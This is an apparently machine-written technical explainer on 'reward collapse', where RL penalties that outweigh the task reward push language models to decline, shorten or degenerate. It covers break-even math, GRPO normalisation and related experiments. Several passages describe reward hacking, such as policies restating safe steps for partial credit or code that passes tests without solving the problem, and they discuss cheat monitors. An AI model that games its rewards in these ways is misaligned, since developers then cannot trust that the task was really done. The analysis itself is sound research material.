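# Reward collapse when a training penalty outweighs the task reward: why models give up or produce abnormal outputs

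## Rewards, penalties and what reward collapse means

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a rule gives each one a numerical score, and the model shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Developers usually start with a reward for doing the task, then subtract penalties for things they dislike, such as wrong answers or needless length. If the penalties outweigh the reward the model can expect from trying, training can push it to give up, return empty answers or produce malformed text, a failure sometimes called reward collapse.

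In an invented example, a model solves a certain kind of hard problem 20% of the time. Success earns 1 point, and every attempt carries a penalty of 0.3, perhaps because the developers want shorter attempts. An attempt therefore averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points. The model can also decline, which earns 0. Since 0 is more than −0.1, training will make declining more common until the model hardly ever tries, and the one problem in five that it could have solved goes unsolved. With a penalty of 0.1, an attempt would average +0.1 points, and training would favor attempting instead. With the penalty at 0.3, the break-even success rate is 30%, and attempting scores better than declining only above that rate.

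### How training changes the model

The model in training is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses the field's standard terms, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. If the response is scored only at the end, the sum of the rewards is that one score. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, which training then scores.

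Training tries to raise the expected reward, meaning the average score over all prompts and over the policy's own random choices:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $R$ the score, and $\theta$ the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. The practical substitute, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes, is to sample some prompts, let the current policy respond, and average the scores. The policy-gradient method then adjusts the weights in the direction

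$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first factor is the advantage, the amount by which the response beat a baseline $b(x)$, which is often the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The second is the change in the weights that would make response $y$ more likely. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one less likely. Lambert points out that a baseline that doesn't depend on the response reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. Adding a constant to every score therefore makes no difference. A response that scored -0.1 becomes more likely if the others scored -0.3, and a penalty of 0.3 on every attempt has exactly the same effect as a bonus of 0.3 for declining.

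Suppose that in ten rollouts of the invented case, the policy attempts the problem five times, succeeds once and declines the other five times. The success scores 0.7, the four failures score -0.3 each and the refusals score 0, so the average is -0.05. The success has an advantage of +0.75, so training reinforces it. But the four failures have advantages of -0.25 each, or -1.00 together, which outweighs the success and leaves the five attempts with a net advantage of -0.25. Each refusal has an advantage of +0.05. Without the 0.3 penalty, the attempts in the same ten rollouts would have had a net advantage of +0.5.

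Common algorithms that lack a separate network for estimating the value of each token usually give every token in a response the same advantage, so a penalty for one clumsy line also counts against the sound reasoning around it. One of these algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the spread of scores among the responses to a prompt, so a small penalty can have a large effect.

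The invented case holds the success rate at 20%. In real training, successful attempts also make the model better at solving the problem, so its success rate might pass break-even before it stops trying. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for submitting nothing. Training changes both the probability that the policy attempts the problem and the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the policy starts by attempting the problem 25% of the time, attempts vanish and the success probability stalls at about 31%, but if it starts at 50%, it recovers. An average reward below zero at the start of training is therefore a warning sign but doesn't guarantee collapse, because the result also depends on how many attempts remain to learn from.

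### Rewards that a program can check

In earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the score instead, which is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add up all primes below 20. The model writes its final answer inside an agreed marker, and the program extracts it and checks that it equals 77. For code, the program runs unit tests and typically awards 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails, though some set-ups give partial credit for the share that pass.

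The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the typical values as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or -1 for an incorrect one. The choice between 0 and -1 makes little difference as long as every response is either right or wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use +1 and -1, and note that common algorithms re-centre the scores on zero anyway. The choice matters more once a third response, such as a refusal, reliably earns 0. A wrong answer then scores the same as a refusal if wrong answers earn 0, and one point less if they earn -1.

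### The common penalties and their purposes

A reward based only on correctness leaves out nearly everything else about a response, including its length, its readability and whether the model reached the answer honestly. Developers therefore use reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to guide learning towards the task they intended. The usual penalties are terms of this kind, and each addresses a real problem.

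Plain right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, which is the case for penalising wrong answers. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) takes up an argument by Kalai and colleagues that this is part of why language models state falsehoods with confidence. The remedy is to score a right answer +1, a wrong answer $-\lambda$ and abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") 0. A rational agent that knew its chances of being right would answer when it was confident enough and abstain otherwise, but a policy adjusted gradually in training may not learn to do the same.

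Length penalties are mostly about cost. Under a reward for correctness alone, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, observe, a correct answer earns the same whether the model spent 50 tokens on it or 2,000, and nothing discourages the model from writing thousands. The company Cursor, in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) on a coding model, gives a subtler aim: quick answers to easy requests and longer thought on hard ones. Its penalty is

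$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ measures the length of the work and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The cost of one more unit of work is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the work goes on. An extra step thus costs more in a short job than in a job that already runs to hundreds of steps. A different reason appears in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026), where the task is to complete a single line of code. Models tend to carry on and write many lines, and since the reward attaches to the whole output, the credit for a correct first line would spread to everything after it.

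Format penalties exist because the program that scores an answer cannot find it if the model leaves out the agreed marker. Developers therefore either reward the right layout or deduct points for the wrong one. Penalties for invalid actions are similar, and apply to agents, which are models that act through software tools over many turns. The coding agent in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) earns 1 if its final patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. It can also lose up to 0.5 for an overlong message and 0.5 for a tool error, but the sum of these two penalties is limited to 0.25 in either direction and goes only into the advantage of the turn that incurred them. Commands that the system rejects add a further penalty to the whole attempt.

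Language models can also repeat the same phrase over and over. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which describes a system for detecting forged images and text, lowers the reward by the share of three-word sequences in a response that are repeats. If a response has 100 such sequences and only 40 are distinct, the reward falls by 0.6.

Repetition can also be a form of cheating. When a reward gives partial credit for sound intermediate steps, a policy can earn more by restating safe early steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a grading model to flag this circular reasoning. A flagged response that never reaches the right answer loses 0.3, and one that omits the answer box loses 0.5. The total cannot fall below 0, so a looping response with 0.4 in partial credit keeps 0.1, and one with 0.2 ends at 0 instead of going negative. In coding tasks, the cheating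 is more often a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In both cases, the penalty is meant to stop training from reinforcing a trick that the checker would otherwise reward.

The last common penalty concerns how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting objective as

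$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge; $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. The textbook's reason for this term, the KL anchor, is that a policy free to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives stability and fluency as further reasons. Lambert reports that many set-ups for training reasoning models now switch the anchor off, though *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a model with a trillion parameters, keeps it to limit drift. Unlike the other penalties, the anchor should in principle discourage giving up if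 the reference model attempts nearly everything, because a policy that declines nearly everything would be penalised for diverging from it.

Real rewards combine several of these terms. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes one for mathematics. A correct answer scores 1.0 up to a length of 25,600 tokens, after which the score falls to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer scores -1.0 if it is very short and rises to -0.5 by 3,702 tokens, because the designers wanted the model to think longer about problems it was getting wrong. A response that never reaches its end marker scores -0.5, and one with a malformed reasoning block scores -1.0. A repetition penalty carries one eighth of the weight of this accuracy score, and training adds a weak KL anchor. This reward does not favor giving up. A brief refusal would presumably score -1.0 like any other short wrong answer,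 which is worse than a long attempt that fails, whereas in the invented case a refusal avoided the only penalty.

### Reward collapse and other uses of the phrase

A fallback response is one that the policy can always give at little or no penalty. Declining is the most obvious example, but stopping early or asking the user a question can also be one. Reward collapse here means that training drifts towards fallback responses, or towards degenerate ones such as empty, copied or malformed text, while performance on the task falls. A model that learns to decline the questions it would have got wrong, and still answers the rest, has not collapsed, because a penalty for wrong answers is meant to produce that behaviour.

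The name "reward collapse" is a little misleading, since the reward itself need not fall. In the invented case, the average score starts at -0.05, when the policy attempts half the time, and climbs towards 0 as the attempts disappear, while the share of rollouts that solve the problem drops from one in ten to none. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model in this condition as optimising for "penalty avoidance rather than reward maximization". That describes the behaviour well, but the algorithm is still maximising reward, because once penalties dominate the score, a policy scores highest by avoiding them.

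Lee and colleagues use "reward collapse" in nearly this sense, though only for length penalties, where the signs are a sudden and severe drop in both response length and accuracy. An unrelated use from 2023 describes how reward models trained on human rankings can end up giving the same distribution of rewards to very different prompts. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the phrase means a rapid breakdown of training when many training examples share the same long opening.

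Entropy collapse is also distinct from reward collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) describes it as the concentration of a model's probability on a small set of tokens, so that its responses lose variety. This can happen to a model that still attempts every problem.

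## When giving up earns more than trying

Whether training pushes a policy to give up depends on what an attempt scores on average and what the fallback response scores. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds, $R$ the reward for success, $C$ the average penalty that an attempt incurs, and $G$ the average score of the fallback response. An attempt then averages $pR-C$, so attempting pays only if

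$$pR-C>G$$

The break-even success rate is the value of $p$ that makes the two sides equal:

$$p^*=\frac{G+C}{R}$$

In the invented case from the previous section, $R=1$, $C=0.3$ and $G=0$, so the break-even rate is 30%. Doubling the reward for success would halve that rate to 15%, while a reward of 0.1 for declining would raise it to 40%.

### Wrong answers and false alarms

A penalty for wrong answers falls only on failures, so its average size shrinks as the policy improves. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and abstention 0, then $C=(1-p)\lambda$, and answering pays only if

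$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The break-even success rate is 0.5 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.75 at $\lambda=3$. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets more reward on average by abstaining when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25.

A developer who wants the finished model to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right might therefore choose $\lambda=3$. But training usually starts with a weaker model. If the model initially solves 20% of the problems and could eventually learn to solve 80%, an early attempt averages a reward of 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, so the penalty discourages the practice it needs to reach 80%. Some language models trained with such penalties stop answering.

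The score for abstaining matters as much as the penalty. If abstention earns $G$ instead of 0, the break-even rate becomes $(\lambda+G)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, lowering the abstention score from 0 to $-0.5$ reduces the rate from 0.5 to 0.25. If abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, the rate is 0 and a policy never gains by abstaining, but this also removes the incentive to abstain on questions it cannot answer.

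Penalties for cheating can discourage attempts even if the policy never cheats. Imagine a monitor that wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest attempts, each of which then loses $P$ points. The average penalty is $fP$, so with a fallback worth 0, an honest attempt pays only if

$$pR>fP$$

If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, the penalty is 10 and success earns 1, honest attempts must succeed 20% of the time to break even. On any harder problem, a refusal scores better than an honest attempt because it contains no work for the monitor to flag. This assumes that a flagged success keeps its reward. If the flag also cancels the reward, the break-even rate rises to 20.4%.

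A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, and the policy may not be able to distinguish them. For example, with $\lambda=3$, a policy might solve half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it can tell them apart, it scores best by answering the easy ones, for an average of 0.6 points each, and declining the hard ones. If it can't, its average success rate is 50% and answering earns an average of −1 point per problem. It then scores best by declining everything, including the easy problems.

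### Why a negative score is not enough

These conditions depend on how an attempt's average score compares with the alternative's, not on whether it is above zero. The comparison is easiest to see in a task that takes many steps. For example, an agent might lose 0.08 for every step and have two options: take 20 steps to reach a goal worth 1, or take 2 steps to leave through an exit.

| Route | Cost of steps | Score at the end | Total |
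|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.60 | +1 | −0.60 |
| Exit that costs 1 | −0.16 | −1 | −1.16 |
| Free exit | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |

If leaving costs 1, the agent does best to continue to the goal, even though it finishes with −0.6. If leaving is free, it does best to quit. The two routes tie when leaving costs 0.44. Finishing can be better even when leaving is free. At a step cost of 0.052, the goal route totals −0.04 and the free exit −0.104, so the agent should finish the task even though it loses points.

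*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to a pure test of negative reward. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, to train a small reasoning language model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response scored −0.5. The responses grew longer, which Fatemi and colleagues attribute to the way PPO averages a penalty over the tokens of a response, making the penalty per token smaller when a failed response is longer. No response available to the model scored better than −0.5, so giving up could not earn it more. The experiment can't show what the model would have done if "I don't know" had earned 0, but it does show that a model that receives only negative scores doesn't necessarily give up.

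### Adding a constant to every reward

If each episode (one complete run at a task) consists of a single scored response, a constant $k$ added to every score cancels out, as in the previous section. It does not cancel when the agent collects a reward at every step and can influence how many steps it takes, because an episode of $T$ steps then gains $kT$, and long episodes gain more than short ones. In the example where exiting scores 0, the agent quits at a step penalty of 0.08. Adding 0.08 to every step removes the penalty, so the agent heads for the goal, which scores 1. Adding 0.10 instead gives the agent 0.02 per step, so it would score 1.4 by reaching the goal in 20 steps but 5 by wandering and arriving after 200.

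A hint in AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7*, part of an open collection of textbook problems, gives the general rule: the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward per step. If steps earn $r$ each and have no other effect on the score, the value of policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(r)=E_\pi+r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

where $E_\pi$ is the average score at the end of the episode and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$ the average number of steps. Plotted against $r$, each policy is a straight line, and a policy that takes longer has a steeper one. The best policy changes where two lines cross. In the example with a free exit, the lines for the goal and the exit cross at a step cost of 1/18, or about 0.056.

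The exercise concerns a small grid world in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in one corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with an obstacle inside it. One exit is worth +1, and another, directly below it, is worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other the rest of the time. The reward per step is the same everywhere, and the chapter describes how the best policy changes with it:

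- Between −0.0221 and 0, the agent takes no risks. Beside the −1 exit it steers directly away, even if this means bumping into a wall many times.
- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the other one.
- At −1.6284 or below, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1.
- Above 0, it avoids both exits and collects rewards for ever.

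The agent switches to the −1 exit in the square right beside it, which is one move from that exit and two from the +1 exit. If moves never slipped, the +1 exit would be worth 2 points more and take one more step, so the agent would choose the −1 exit only if the penalty per step exceeded 2. Slips narrow the difference in value because an agent heading for +1 sometimes lands in −1. According to the equations, heading for +1 earns about 1.57 points more on average from the exits and takes about 0.95 more steps. The two choices therefore tie at a step penalty of 1.57/0.95, or about 1.65, slightly more than the 1.6284 printed in the third edition. With either figure, the agent accepts the penalty for leaving when it expects to lose more by continuing.

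#### What an episode earns after it ends

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert, and the agent earns more for steps that resemble the expert's. Once an episode ends, every later step counts as a reward of 0. One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so the agent learns to keep going because ending the episode would forfeit further reward. If the reward is instead $\log D$, which is always negative, the agent learns to finish early to avoid further penalties.

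Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive formula, they calculate rewards of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and close to 0 for going back, which the expert never does. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's path earns about 0.77. An agent that goes to the second state, returns to the first and then repeats the expert's path earns about 1.06, because it collects the reward for the first move twice.

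Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent could do with a constant reward that carried no information about the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that scores by staying upright, they froze an untrained discriminator so that it gave every step a probability of 0.5 and the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. The agent still reached roughly a third of the expert's score, because falling over would have stopped the rewards. On robot-arm tasks that called for speed, the always-positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Another formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can give rewards of either sign, but they tend to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily spot an untrained policy. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

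They fixed this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0. If later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step and an agent receives the constant $k$ forever, including after the episode ends, every policy gains $k/(1-\gamma)$, so the constant again cancels when policies are compared. Adding a constant matters only when the reward after the ending stays at 0 while all the other rewards change.

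Using one learned reward for every ending still has a limitation, because a task may end in several ways and only some of them count as completing it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points this out and reports that an agent trained with the always-negative reward $\log D$ failed to learn the task when an episode could end in several ways. A penalty per step usefully encourages an agent to hurry when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but it may encourage the agent to take the quickest ending when there are others. Language models nearly always have other endings available, since they can finish a response with an answer, a refusal or nothing at all. A fixed penalty per token is also a negative constant, and it can shorten answers until accuracy falls.

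### How an abandoned task stays abandoned

The break-even condition treats $p$ as fixed, but a policy gets better at a task mainly by attempting it. Let $a$ be the probability that it makes an attempt. Its average score on the task is

$$J=a(pR-C)+(1-a)G$$

and the effects of small changes in $a$ and in $p$ are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=pR-C-G,\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=aR$$

where $C$ is a fixed cost per attempt. Below break-even, the left-hand expression is negative and training reduces the number of attempts. The right-hand one measures how much the policy gains from becoming more skilled, and it shrinks in proportion to $a$. A policy that has almost stopped attempting a task therefore has almost no incentive to improve at it, and without improvement it stays below break-even.

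When a policy gives up more often, its training samples are less likely to include a success. If it solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts is 81% when it attempts the problem half the time, 15% when it attempts one time in 20, and 3% at one time in 100.

Removing the penalty later may not quickly get the model to try again. A language model picks each token by converting scores into probabilities. If a policy chooses between attempting and declining in this way, training pushes it back towards attempting with a strength proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of an attempt. The push is about 25 times weaker at 1% attempts than at 50%, even if attempting earns the same reward in both cases. Recovery is more likely if the policy can practise on similar problems, because it uses the same weights for all of them and may become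 better at the abandoned problem without attempting it. It still has to make some attempts at that problem before training can reward the improvement.

#### Standing still in Mountain Car

The clearest demonstration of this loop is continuous Mountain Car, a classic test problem. A car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent chooses a force between −1 and 1 at each step, and 0.1 times the square of that force is subtracted from its reward. Reaching the top adds 100, while a car that applies no force for the whole episode, which stops after 999 steps, scores 0.

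Using full force for an entire episode incurs a penalty of 99.9, so any successful attempt, however inefficient, scores more than standing still. But an untrained policy rarely succeeds. If it picks forces uniformly at random, the penalty averages about 0.033 per step, or about 33 over a full episode. It would have to reach the top in roughly a third of its episodes to score more than a car that never moves. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an earlier documentation page for the task, describes how an agent that doesn't find the target soon enough learns that it is better not to move, and then never finds it.

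Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, ran 1,000 trials each of two versions of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and counted the steps until the car first reached the top. DDPG got there within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials with random noise added to its actions, and in 42% with noise added to its network's weights. They then tried a search method that ignores the reward. It picks a random target behaviour, such as a range of positions, and makes small random changes to whichever earlier policy came closest. This method reached the top in about 3,800 steps on average, or roughly four episodes, often while its policies were still essentially random.

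The comparison is good evidence that the penalty, rather than the difficulty of the driving, kept DDPG in the valley. The reward can't explain the whole gap, because the search method also differs from DDPG in other ways, including how it varies its behaviour. But Colas and colleagues ruled out the explanation that a simpler policy made the search's job easier, since the search did just as well with a network the same size as DDPG's.

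Other algorithms can get stuck in the same place. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) note in *PC-PG* that doing nothing is a local optimum in this task, meaning that small changes to the policy only lower its score. PPO never escaped it in their experiments. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), trained policies ended up either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley. Both outcomes came from the same task, so the size of the penalty alone could not determine which one a run would reach. Extra rewards that guided the agent's choice of actions made a large difference, and with the best of these schemes the car reached the goal in every trial.

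## How the training algorithm can magnify a small penalty

The break-even condition compares the size of a penalty with the size of the reward, but GRPO can make these sizes almost irrelevant because it rescales the scores within each group of rollouts. On a problem that the policy never solves, a penalty of a few thousandths of a point can therefore affect training as much as the difference between success and failure does on other problems.

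### How group normalisation discards scale

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average score $\mu$ from each score $R_i$ and divides the result by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the scores spread, to get the advantage $A_i$:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(R_1-\mu)^2+\dots+(R_G-\mu)^2}{G}},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

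Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that dividing by $\sigma$ changes the aim of training, while subtracting the average does not, because the average is an ordinary baseline. If every score in a group were 100 times smaller, $\sigma$ would also be 100 times smaller, and the advantages would stay the same.

Suppose that all eight rollouts on a hard problem fail, and that a length penalty takes 0.002 points from the four shorter ones and 0.008 from the four longer ones. Their advantages match those of a group with four successes and four failures:

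| Group of eight | Scores | Average | $\sigma$ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes, four failures | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| Eight failures, small penalties | −0.002 and −0.008 | −0.005 | 0.003 | +1 and −1 |

Training reinforces the shorter failures here as strongly as it reinforces correct answers in the other group. Some implementations use $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the standard deviation, or add a constant such as 0.0001 to it to avoid dividing by zero. In this example, those changes shrink the advantages by less than 10%.

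Without the penalty, all eight failures would score 0, every advantage would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, a paper on penalising specific bad actions by agents, express this through the variance, which is $\sigma^2$. If the score is the outcome $O$ plus another term $\Phi$ with weight $\beta$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

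When every rollout fails, $O$ doesn't vary, so the penalty is the only signal. Its weight cancels because $\sigma$ is proportional to $\beta$, so halving the penalty changes nothing in these groups.

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes a training run with 16 rollouts per prompt in which nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early on, and about 35% still had none at the end.

If one of the eight rollouts succeeds and scores about 1, $\sigma$ rises to about 0.33, and the 0.006-point gap between a short failure and a long one changes the advantage by only 0.018. In the group without a success, the same gap changes the advantage by 2, about 110 times as much. The penalty therefore has its greatest effect on the problems that the policy solves least often.

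### A higher break-even rate

Group normalisation can also push a policy to give up when attempting would earn more on average. Suppose that success earns 1, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.005, and declining earns 0. Attempting should then be better than declining whenever the success rate is above 0.5%. At a success rate of 10%, an attempt earns 0.095 on average.

When four rollouts in a group attempt the problem and four decline, a 10% success rate leaves about 66% of such groups with no success. In those groups, each attempt has an advantage of −1 and each rollout that declines has +1, so the attempts' advantages sum to −4. In a group with one success, the successful rollout has an advantage of +2.65, but the three failures have negative advantages, so the sum for the four attempts is only about +1.5. Averaged over all the groups, the sum is about −2.1, so training favors declining.

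The two options tie when attempts succeed about 25% of the time. For groups with this even split, dividing by $\sigma$ raises the break-even rate from 0.5% to about 25%, and reducing the penalty further would barely lower it. This is because GRPO gives equal weight to a group without a success, where the scores differ by 0.005, and a group with one, where they differ by about 1.

### One unusual rollout

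Early in training, a policy that normally attempts everything may decline only once in a group. Let one rollout score $d$ points more than the other $G-1$, which all score the same. It beats the average by $d(G-1)/G$, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Its advantage is therefore

$$A=\frac{d(G-1)/G}{d\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

The difference $d$ cancels, so the advantage depends only on the number of rollouts. It is about 2.65 with 8 rollouts and 3.87 with 16. A rollout that scores lower than the others gets the same value with a minus sign. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for a rare correct answer, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of rollouts that are correct, and notes that it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

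A large advantage is useful when a rare correct answer receives it. But if seven failed attempts each lose 0.001 points and the eighth rollout is a refusal that loses nothing, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct solution among eight attempts would get.

The effect on the whole group is smaller. Bay and Yearick show that when $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the total update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This factor is 0.33 when one rollout in eight differs from the rest and 0.5 for an even split. They derive it for scores of 0 and 1, but it holds for any two different scores because the scale cancels. Without the division, the update from the lone refusal would be about 3,000 times smaller. Optimisers often rescale the combined update from all the prompts in a batch, so in practice the division gives the hard prompt far more influence relative to the others.

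### What happens in real training

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a case of this magnification with rewards instead of penalties. The task is to recommend items, and the score depends on how many of up to 40 people named each item. If only one list in a group contains a hit, the hit earns the same advantage whether one person or all 40 named the item. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained without trouble once the researchers controlled for length. They describe the magnification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

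If a penalty comes from an imperfect judge, tiny errors in its scores can determine the direction of an update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the rewards' standard deviation improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

Dropping the division everywhere can cause other problems. In the tool-use experiments of *GDPO* (2026), small models earned one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Models trained without the division never produced the right format, compared with 76% of the time under ordinary GRPO and 81% with each reward normalised separately. But separate normalisation magnifies a tiny penalty to a full-sized spread in every group, including those with successes, unless the developer applies a small weight afterwards.

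Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which $\sigma$ is zero. If the filter checks the total score, it keeps a group of eight failed attempts whose penalties differ, so it has to check the task reward instead.

#### When the penalty is the only signal

Li and Shi tested the extreme case by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems. They penalised proof steps that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing a proof. The success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, since the easiest way to avoid errors was to attempt no steps. When they added a reward for progress, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached a perfect success rate. Every run that used only rewards for progress kept proving theorems.

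In their software-repair experiment, by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model became more active even though it solved almost nothing. The score combined penalties, such as one for repeating a failed command, with rewards for running tests and making edits. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. The rewards directly explain part of that rise, but the penalised behaviours also became rarer. An idle attempt received none of the rewards for activity, so doing nothing no longer scored best among failed attempts. The model still fixed no bugs, so the experiment shows only that a penalty can apply to unsolved tasks without making a model passive.

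### Where the lost probability goes

A negative advantage makes a response less likely, which makes other responses more likely. Zhu and colleagues show that penalising one token lowers its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

In a hypothetical update, the penalised token starts with a probability of 10%. Its logit falls by 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.45, while the logit of every other token rises by 0.5 times that token's own probability.

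| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised token | 10% | 5.3% |
| Favourite | 60% | 67.0% |
| Second alternative | 25% | 23.4% |
| Third alternative | 5% | 4.2% |

The most likely token gains more probability than the penalised token loses, and the other two alternatives also become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely.

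Penalising a mistake helps if the policy's most likely output is a better way to solve the problem. If the most likely output is a refusal, penalising an attempt makes the refusal more likely, and group normalisation may also reinforce it directly by giving it a positive advantage.

#### When penalising wrong answers weakens right ones

Correct and incorrect responses often share most of their reasoning, and training changes the same weights for both. Penalising the incorrect one can therefore lower the probability of the correct one, or stop it from rising. This effect is called likelihood displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues measured it on mathematics problems with three small models in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). For each question, they sampled eight responses, kept the question only if some were right and some wrong,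 made a single GRPO update, and checked whether the correct responses had become more likely. They restored the original weights before the next question.

Some correct responses became less likely, although the update was meant to reinforce them. When the researchers removed the negative advantages, the likelihood of correct responses increased much more, with gains several times as large for many of the worst-affected questions. The gains were smallest where a wrong response was nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. A format penalty can therefore weaken the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

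Negative updates were still useful overall. Training one of the models only on its correct responses gave an average score 1.3% lower than ordinary GRPO.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects the same effect to training breakdowns in agents that answer questions with a search engine. In the paper's main example, the likelihood of correct responses first stagnated, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply and training broke down. In tests of single updates between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions.

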